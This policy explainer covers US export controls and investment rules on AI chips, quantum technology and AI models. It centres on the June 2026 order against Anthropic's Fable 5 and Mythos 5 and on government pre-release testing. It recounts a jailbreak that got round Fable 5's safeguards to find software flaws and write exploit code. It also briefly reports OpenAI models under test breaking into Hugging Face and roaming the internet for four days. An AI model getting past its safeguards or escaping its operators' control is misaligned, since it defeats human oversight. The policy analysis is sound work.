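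Taiwan has the oldest and broadest controls of the three on investment in China. Its investors need permission from the economics ministry to invest there, and they cannot invest in some activities at all. Officials have long limited Taiwanese chipmakers' plants in China to older generations of technology. Taiwanese investors therefore get an official answer before they commit money, while investors under the American rule do not.

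### Does other money replace American money?

Supporters of the American rule argue that an investor can help a rival's armed forces without exporting anything. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, quoted by Wiseman and Tang, says capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". The rule only partly fits a concern about investors sharing expertise. It exempts people who buy listed shares in Hong Kong, who give the company no advice, but it also bans tiny private stakes whose owners never speak to the founders.

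Critics reply that Chinese companies can get money elsewhere. Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University found in 2023 that American investors had taken part in 17% of investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. Those deals raised 37% of the total money invested, including contributions from other investors. The Chinese government has since announced a venture fund intended to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for fields including AI and quantum technology. DeepSeek built its V3 model with backing from a Chinese hedge fund.

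Expertise is harder to replace than cash, but much of it was already in China. When the American venture firm Sequoia announced in 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese business, the Chinese partners kept running it under the name HongShan. An American ban cannot remove what they had learned about choosing and building companies. It can still cut founders off from new contacts in the United States, which is probably its largest effect.

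The ban also puts American companies at a disadvantage. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury is concerned that European drug companies could keep using Chinese discoveries while American ones could not. It expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules. Without such rules, a foreign fund might avoid hiring Americans for its China team.

The Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. That number cannot settle the argument, because it leaves out deals that investors abandoned and doesn't show who funded those companies instead. The case that the ban denies China money is especially weak for quantum technology, because the Chinese state pays for much of the country's quantum research.

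## Export controls on AI chips and quantum technology

A Chinese AI company that loses its American investors may find others, but it cannot easily replace American chips. The US companies Nvidia and AMD design many of the most powerful AI chips, and the US Commerce Department decides which foreign customers may have them. The department also controls exports of quantum computers, the refrigerators that cool them and the know-how for making their parts. Its controls can apply to goods shipped between other countries, such as a chip sent from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia. They can also apply to a conversation between two engineers in Colorado if one of them is a foreign national.

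### Classification, licences and lists

An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number. The number for quantum computers is 4A906, where 4 stands for computers and A for equipment. A D in place of the A would mean software, and an E know-how. In this numbering scheme, which appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), final three digits between 900 and 979 mark controls that the United States shares with some partner countries but that the older international regimes have not adopted.

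Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's classification, destination, recipient and intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews licence applications with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. A licence exception removes the need to apply if a shipment meets certain conditions. A general licence has much the same effect because it gives advance permission to everyone who meets its terms.

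Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export. If a Chinese citizen working in Colorado opens a file that explains how to make a controlled qubit chip, the law treats her employer as having exported technology to China. If she had later become a permanent resident of Canada, the quantum rules would treat her as Canadian. American citizens and green-card holders are not foreign persons, wherever they were born.

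The Entity List names companies, institutions and people that the government considers a security risk. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides whom to add. For many of those listed, suppliers need a licence to provide anything subject to the export regulations, even an office printer that other buyers could get without one.

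Two further rules extend American control to goods made abroad. One covers foreign products in which controlled American content exceeds a set share, usually 25%. The other, the foreign direct product rule, covers certain goods made with American technology or machines, even if they contain no American parts. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American machines and design software, so this rule lets Commerce regulate chips that never enter the United States.

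### Which chips the rules cover

Commerce rates AI chips by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Under the definition Commerce adopted in October 2023, a chip falls into the top category, 3A090.a, if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, which is about 30% of the H200's. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. Without this density test, a buyer could assemble a powerful system from many small chips that each stayed under the main limit. Other categories cover some less powerful data-centre chips and high-bandwidth memory, the fast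 memory that AI chips need.

### H200 sales to China

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse such exports. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review on 15 January. According to Pillsbury, this applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table uses the manufacturers' published speeds.

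| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The TPP limit sits just above AMD's chip, which suggests that officials chose the products first and the number afterwards.

Under the rule's text in the Federal Register, the chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply and that production for China will not take factory capacity from them. It must also certify that the buyer has adequate security procedures and that an independent laboratory tests the chips in the United States.

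A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States on its way to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American tariffs rose at the same time on chips with the same performance thresholds, so the government can also collect tariffs on chips sent by this route.

The supply conditions protect American buyers, but neither they nor the fee limits what a Chinese developer can do with an H200. One security argument for the sales is that Chinese developers who can buy from Nvidia have less reason to help Huawei improve its chips. But each H200 also gives them computing power that Huawei may not be able to supply for years. An American licence does not guarantee a sale, because China has its own limits on foreign chips.

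### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there on rented chips and download the result. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this as a loophole that the US Commerce Department acted to close in November.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The bureau reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online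 shoppers.

The licence covers the chips but depends on how the data centre uses them. If a centre buys chips for Japanese customers and later wants to rent a large number to a Chinese company, it must apply before making the change.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at more than 12,000,000 TPP, or 758 H200s. A data centre in Japan could therefore let Chinese customers use 700 H200s without a licence under this rule, but not 800. Data centres that share work and data as a single unit count together.

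Customers can still train a large model below the limit. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H200s would take a little over four months to perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek's V3. A Chinese company might also rent from several unconnected operators, each below the limit. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for running a finished model for many users.

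Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue. The rule also includes claims about whether earlier rentals were legal, and Morrison Foerster considers some of those claims contestable.

The November rule made three other changes:

- **Five more countries:** advanced chips need a licence to go to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whatever their use, because Commerce sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur therefore has an advantage over its Malaysian competitors.
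- **Chip factories:** a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. Designers from certain countries now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption.
- **The AI Diffusion Rule:** Commerce formally withdrew this worldwide licensing scheme, which dated from January 2025 and which it had never enforced. The scheme's control on the weights of AI models went too, although a separate order in June 2026 had dealt with two particular models.

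Commerce distanced itself from the rule to an unusual degree. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over chip sales and that the rule came out the same week as a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

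### Megaspeed

On 23 November, a week after the remote-access rule became public, Commerce added Megaspeed International to the Entity List. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, was suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers. American officials had been investigating it since 2024. It became widely known in November through a scandal that led to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly losing his job, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

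Commerce also listed six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. All seven need a licence for every item under the export regulations, and the bureau will apply a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Commerce cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, but did not find that any diversion had taken place. Megaspeed has described its business as lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) notes that investigations in Singapore and the United States are continuing.

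Risk is a low standard for a listing that could ruin a company whose business is running American chips. The argument for the low standard is that it lets the government act quickly, since a criminal case can take years and chips that reach China are unlikely to come back. The listing does not take away the chips Megaspeed already has, but it makes them harder to maintain because the licence requirement also covers spare parts and controlled software.

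### Have the chip controls slowed China?

Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The obstacle is chips rather than electricity, which China has plenty of. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

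This is good evidence that China has not replaced the chips it cannot freely buy, but weaker evidence of how much the chip controls have achieved. A comparison of two sites does not measure the gap between two countries, and leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's own limits on foreign chips also reduce its supply. Separate American and allied controls on chipmaking machines probably explain much of Huawei's low output.

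DeepSeek says that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). This does not mean that DeepSeek could train its best models on them, because training requires large numbers of chips to work together reliably for weeks. But serving users also takes a great deal of computing power, and each Huawei chip that does this work can free an Nvidia chip for training.

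The controls seem to have affected China's computing power more than the quality of its best models, which are only some months behind the leading American ones. Computing power also matters to security agencies because it limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once, for example to search for software flaws. Chinese developers would very likely be closer to the lead if they could buy as many chips as they wanted, but nobody can measure by how much.

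### Which quantum computers need a licence

The quantum rule of September 2024 applies two main tests to a computer, its number of physical qubits and its error rate. The error rate is the average for the controlled-NOT gate, a basic operation that flips one qubit if another is 1. Qubits count only if the machine can control them fully and perform a joint operation on any pair.

| Number of qubits | Needs a licence if the error rate is no more than |
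|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

The error limits get looser as machines grow because a computer with more qubits can tolerate more errors and still correct them. A 120-qubit machine with an error rate of 0.2% falls outside the control, but a 240-qubit machine with the same error rate needs a licence. The rule does not cover quantum annealers, which are designed for optimisation problems and not for general algorithms such as Shor's.

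An American would not need a licence under this entry to export a 20-qubit computer to China, but the outbound investment rule would bar them from investing in a Chinese company developing one.

The rule also covers the parts and knowledge needed to build larger machines:

- **Cooling systems** that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at 0.1 kelvin or below for more than 48 hours, and certain two-stage pulse tube cryocoolers. Kelvin measures temperature above absolute zero. Researchers tend to use weaker systems for basic science, though the bureau concedes that the distinction "is not clear-cut".
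- **Cold electronics**, including control chips that work at 4.5 kelvin or below and certain amplifiers for reading the faint signals from qubits. Most machines keep their control electronics outside the refrigerator, and the cables become a serious obstacle as the number of qubits grows.
- **Qubit chips and control or measurement devices** specially designed for a controlled computer.
- **Cryogenic wafer probers**, which speed up the testing of qubit devices.
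- **Purified silicon and germanium** made mostly of isotopes without nuclear spin, a property that can disturb some kinds of qubit.
- **Software and know-how** for developing or producing many of these items.

### The exception for countries with equal controls

These quantum items need a licence for every foreign destination, including close allies. The bureau presumes it will approve exports to a group of friendly countries and refuse those to China, Russia and others. It decides the rest case by case. The bureau introduced the controls before the main international regime had adopted them, because that regime's decisions must be unanimous and Russia is a member.

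The Bureau of Industry and Security created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, to avoid burdening trade with allies. Once a country adopts equivalent technical controls, American companies can send it the items without applying for a licence. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) reports that several countries had already announced or introduced such controls.

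The exception applies item by item. If a country controls exports of quantum computers but not of cryogenic refrigerators, a laboratory there can get an American computer under the exception, but an American supplier must still apply for a licence to send it a refrigerator. Even if approval is likely, the laboratory might buy from another country rather than wait. American suppliers therefore have a commercial interest in allies adopting the same list quickly.

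### Hiring staff from China

The deemed export rules could have made it very hard for American quantum companies to employ Chinese scientists. Showing them controlled technology would have required a licence, and the bureau presumes that it will refuse licences for exports to China. The bureau therefore issued a general licence covering staff from China, Russia and the other countries to which this presumption applies. Both new and existing employees qualify, unless they are on a government blacklist.

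In return, the employer must report each year on the people who receive controlled technology under the licence, giving roughly the information it would put in an individual application. It must also tell the bureau within 30 days of any of them leaving. The bureau can require a licence for any employee whose access concerns it. This supervision is light, since an annual report may arrive months after a new employee has seen the designs.

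The Bureau of Industry and Security explained why it accepted this risk. More than half of American degrees in quantum-related fields go to temporary residents, and demand for experts exceeds supply worldwide. Companies and universities had said that the shortage of talent was one of the largest obstacles to faster progress, and that jobs abroad were becoming more attractive, partly because of uncertainty over American immigration policy. The bureau concluded that licensing these employees individually would be "devastating" to the field.

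The general licence is narrower for know-how about gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the most advanced chips. In this area, it covers Chinese staff only if they already had their jobs on 6 September 2024.

The quantum industry could lose its better terms. In the same document, the bureau asked companies what would happen if it withdrew the general licence, including how they would change their hiring and where they would put future laboratories and factories.

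### The June 2026 quantum order

President Trump signed an executive order on quantum technology on 22 June 2026. The White House first posted it as Executive Order 14411, the number that Baker McKenzie uses, but the official text of the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026) has the number 14413. Most of the order concerns research, manufacturing and training. It does not change any licensing threshold, but it gives officials several tasks on security:

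- **Export controls:** the State and Commerce departments are to work with allies on common policies to keep important quantum technologies from "countries of concern".
- **Investment:** the same departments are to seek common restrictions on investment, while helping American quantum companies reach capital and customers in friendly countries.
- **Research security:** the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is to propose more staff for a team that protects quantum research from spying and cyberattacks and shares warnings with companies and universities.

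The FBI's proposal was due by 21 August, and the State Department's recommendations on using existing international agreements by 20 October. Both go to the President or his advisers, and the order does not require anyone to publish them. A report on the work with allies and an updated National Quantum Strategy are due on 19 December 2026, so any controls that result from them are still to come. The government has taken shares in quantum companies, so it has a financial interest in their foreign sales as well as a security interest in their technology.

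Pillsbury expects export controls, investment screening and research security rules to converge, with closer scrutiny of foreign owners and research partners. Export controls and investment screening already overlap, which can surprise investors from allied countries, because CFIUS ignores the licence exception for countries with equal controls when it decides who must file. A company in such a country might therefore be able to buy an American start-up's quantum refrigerator without a licence, but still have to file with CFIUS before buying a small stake that comes with a board seat.

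## Export controls on AI models

American export law controls chips and the refrigerators used in quantum computers more effectively than it controls AI models, because a customer abroad can use a model that never leaves an American server. The United States has still tried twice to control models directly.

The first attempt to control exports of AI models was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the US Commerce Department never enforced. The rule added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to the control list. It restricted transfers of the weights but not everyday use of the models. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would withdraw the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). In June 2026 the department restricted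 two models far more tightly than the rule would have.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners for defensive work.

Officials were already uneasy about who had access to the Mythos models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Someone close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports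 that a couple of weeks before the order, the White House had threatened export controls over this kind of access.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes.

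A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Its main requirement was that Anthropic obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

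The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that its other models were unaffected.

Talks in Washington the following week ended without a deal. On 26 June, a second letter allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

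### How an "is informed" letter works

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item or activity. The department had often sent such letters to American suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers. The procedure in June went like this:

1. Under the export regulations, Commerce can act if it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will be used by, or diverted to, the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
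2. It informs the company privately in writing. The licence requirement takes effect at once, with no public notice or comment period.
3. The company must stop the transfers named in the letter until it gets a licence. In this case they were sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States.
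4. The requirement lasts until another letter changes or cancels it.

The letter also cited the provision of the 2018 export law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had never before used that provision against a commercially available AI model.

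Anthropic's foreign staff came under the order because of the deemed export rule, which can treat showing model weights to an Indian engineer in San Francisco as an export to India. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein warns in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security had avoided a similar problem in 2024 by issuing a general licence for quantum companies' foreign staff. Anthropic's foreign staff had no such exemption until the letter of 26 June.

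### Is using a model an export?

When a customer in Paris asks Anthropic's chatbot a question, the question goes to a server and an answer comes back, but the model's weights do not move. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what the US Commerce Department was trying to control.

| Possible object of the control | Whom it would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can open the files | Ordinary users never receive them |
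| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive them | The letter targeted the models and did not say which controlled items their answers would help someone develop or use |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Commerce had long treated online use of software as a service, not an export |

Anthropic understood the order to cover any use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau took the view that using software remotely is not an export if the user gets no source code or technology. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January, the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the bureau power over remote access. Because the bill has passed only one chamber, it is weak evidence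 of what existing law means. The opinions are stronger evidence, since the bureau wrote them and companies have relied on them for years.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might decide whether access to an AI model is an export. One argument that it is an export is that access gives away some of the technology inside the model, because a foreign laboratory can send it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using this method, called distillation. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

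The order's geographical reach is also hard to justify. The military intelligence provision concerns a short list of countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. An order limited to people and organisations from the listed countries would have been easier to defend, although Anthropic might still have had to shut the models off because it could not identify those users either.

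Opinions on the order's legality differed, partly because the letter was secret at first. Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, thought there was at least a plausible legal framework. After publication, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He also raised a First Amendment issue, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

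Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court to cancel the order, claiming "existential" harm to its business. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

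The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad avoids this legal problem by requiring a licence to ship the chips rather than treating remote use itself as an export.

### Two accounts of the dispute

Former White House chief AI adviser David Sacks said that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a Politico interview in which a senior White House official described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

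Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also said officials had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

Most of the evidence about the phone calls comes from unnamed people on one side or the other. Their accounts are partly compatible. If a company spends a short deadline arguing that a problem is minor, the officials who set the deadline may think it is refusing to act.

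Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company's 12 June statement had made the problem sound somewhat smaller, mentioning only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws. But when Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

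Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts also thought the danger was overstated. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and more signed later. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took useful tools away from defenders.

Officials had a better argument about the safeguards in general than about these particular flaws. The safeguards were the main difference between the public model and one that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release widely. If Amazon's researchers could get past them in one area within days, someone else might get past them in a more important one. Anthropic, which had said that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually, replied that no developer can prevent every jailbreak and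 that requiring them to would stop nearly all new releases. That is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't settle how serious a weakness must be before a government should step in.

The jailbreak also cannot explain the whole order. A way around Fable 5's safeguards made little difference to Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Concern about those partners is a more likely reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the order came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If so, officials could have addressed that risk by requiring approval for each foreign partner.

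Others suspected the administration of holding a grudge, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use its models, but a White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, points out that the administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China even as it barred the British from using the best American models. But Kahn also quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon.

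Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers, companies and hospitals were testing. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". A control meant to protect the American lead in AI could therefore push allies towards other suppliers.

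### The conditions for restoring access

The letter of 26 June removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Fable 5 stayed offline for another five days.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Lutnick recorded in the letter of 30 June. Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

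Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. However, the new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

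The company also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale measures how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things.

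Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter gives no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The commitments bind only Anthropic, so other developers cannot tell from them what would keep their own models online. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the shutdown, had made government testing voluntary, but developers may not feel free to decline after seeing Anthropic lose its two best models overnight.

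### Limits on emergency orders

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, who could restore access, and whether Commerce had skipped the consultation the law requires before the department controls an emerging technology.

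Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes new rules for such orders:

- Commerce would publish its criteria, including which abilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Congress would then put the criteria into law.
- Before suspending public access to a model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm.
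- The commerce and intelligence committees in both chambers would receive the finding within 48 hours.
- The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

The expiry rule would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 18 days, but it might have weakened the government's negotiating position. Notice to Congress would have given the committees the evidence by 14 June. The written finding would probably have made the most difference, because there is no public evidence that the jailbreak had caused any harm, let alone broad harm.

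But that test may be too strict. If someone found a reliable way to make a public model attack power grids, the government could not suspend the model until an attack was under way. If the test instead required a finding that serious harm was likely to occur soon, officials would still have to set out their evidence, but they could act in time.

The Atlantic Council proposal would also require a written finding from CAISI, which knows more about testing models, before the bureau could restrict a model. But the proposal warns that companies may stop telling CAISI about problems if doing so can lead to a shutdown. Amazon's experience gives companies a reason for caution. The day after its chief executive raised a flaw with officials, a company in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion lost its best products. Mayer Brown suggests a public control that would apply to all developers, using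 a temporary category for items not yet on the export list.

The government has a good case for keeping some power to act quickly. Details of a serious jailbreak can spread online within hours, while public rulemaking usually takes months. A developer can also switch off a closed model everywhere at once, as Anthropic did in less than five hours, whereas nobody can recall chips or published weights. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticizes the June order but accepts that the government needs leverage to slow or stop releases. Under voluntary testing alone, a developer could hear the government's objections and release the model anyway. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

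The case became stronger in July, when OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, says they roamed the internet unchecked for four days. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that month, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Lieu had also signed the June letter questioning Lutnick's order. The two positions are consistent because an export licence controls who may receive a technology and would do little to stop a model acting on its own inside the United States.

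Most of the proposed limits would not slow an emergency order. Officials would publish the criteria in advance, and the report to Congress and the expiry date would come after the order. A notice period would cause delay, so the law would have to let officials waive it in the most urgent cases. Officials would also have to write a finding before issuing the order, but they say they spent hours pleading with Anthropic on 12 June, which would have been enough time to write one.

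## US government testing of AI models before release

When Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic, which was already giving the government some access to its powerful models, promised to give it earlier access. Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary testing agreements with what is now CAISI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

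### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, mainly from cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Under the agreements, CAISI can examine a model before and after its public release.

Developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. The released version might refuse to write attack code, and a tester would then learn about the safeguards but not what someone who stole the weights could do with them. Specialists from other agencies take part through a task force on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, which is particularly useful for tests involving biological and chemical weapons, because a good test question can itself reveal part of the answer.

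By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. It has published few of them. In one public example from December 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart reported on OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its release. To test its cyber abilities, the American testers used 40 public challenges of the kind set in hacking competitions, where the player has to break into a program or crack a code to find hidden text. The o1 model solved 45% of them, while the best of the older models used for comparison solved 35%. It was also the only model to solve three of the cryptography problems.

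A ten-point lead on 40 challenges means solving only four more, and a model's training data may have included solutions to public challenges. The testers set no pass mark, so OpenAI could have released o1 regardless of its score. In June 2026 the White House set a threshold for a test of this kind and gave the decision to an intelligence agency.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. The original draft asked developers for access up to 90 days before release, according to Politico, as cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The signed order asks for up to 30 days. Other parts of the scheme changed less. Tech Policy Press compared the order with the May draft and found that both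 called the framework voluntary and ruled out licensing, although some officials had publicly likened the plan to the approval of new medicines.

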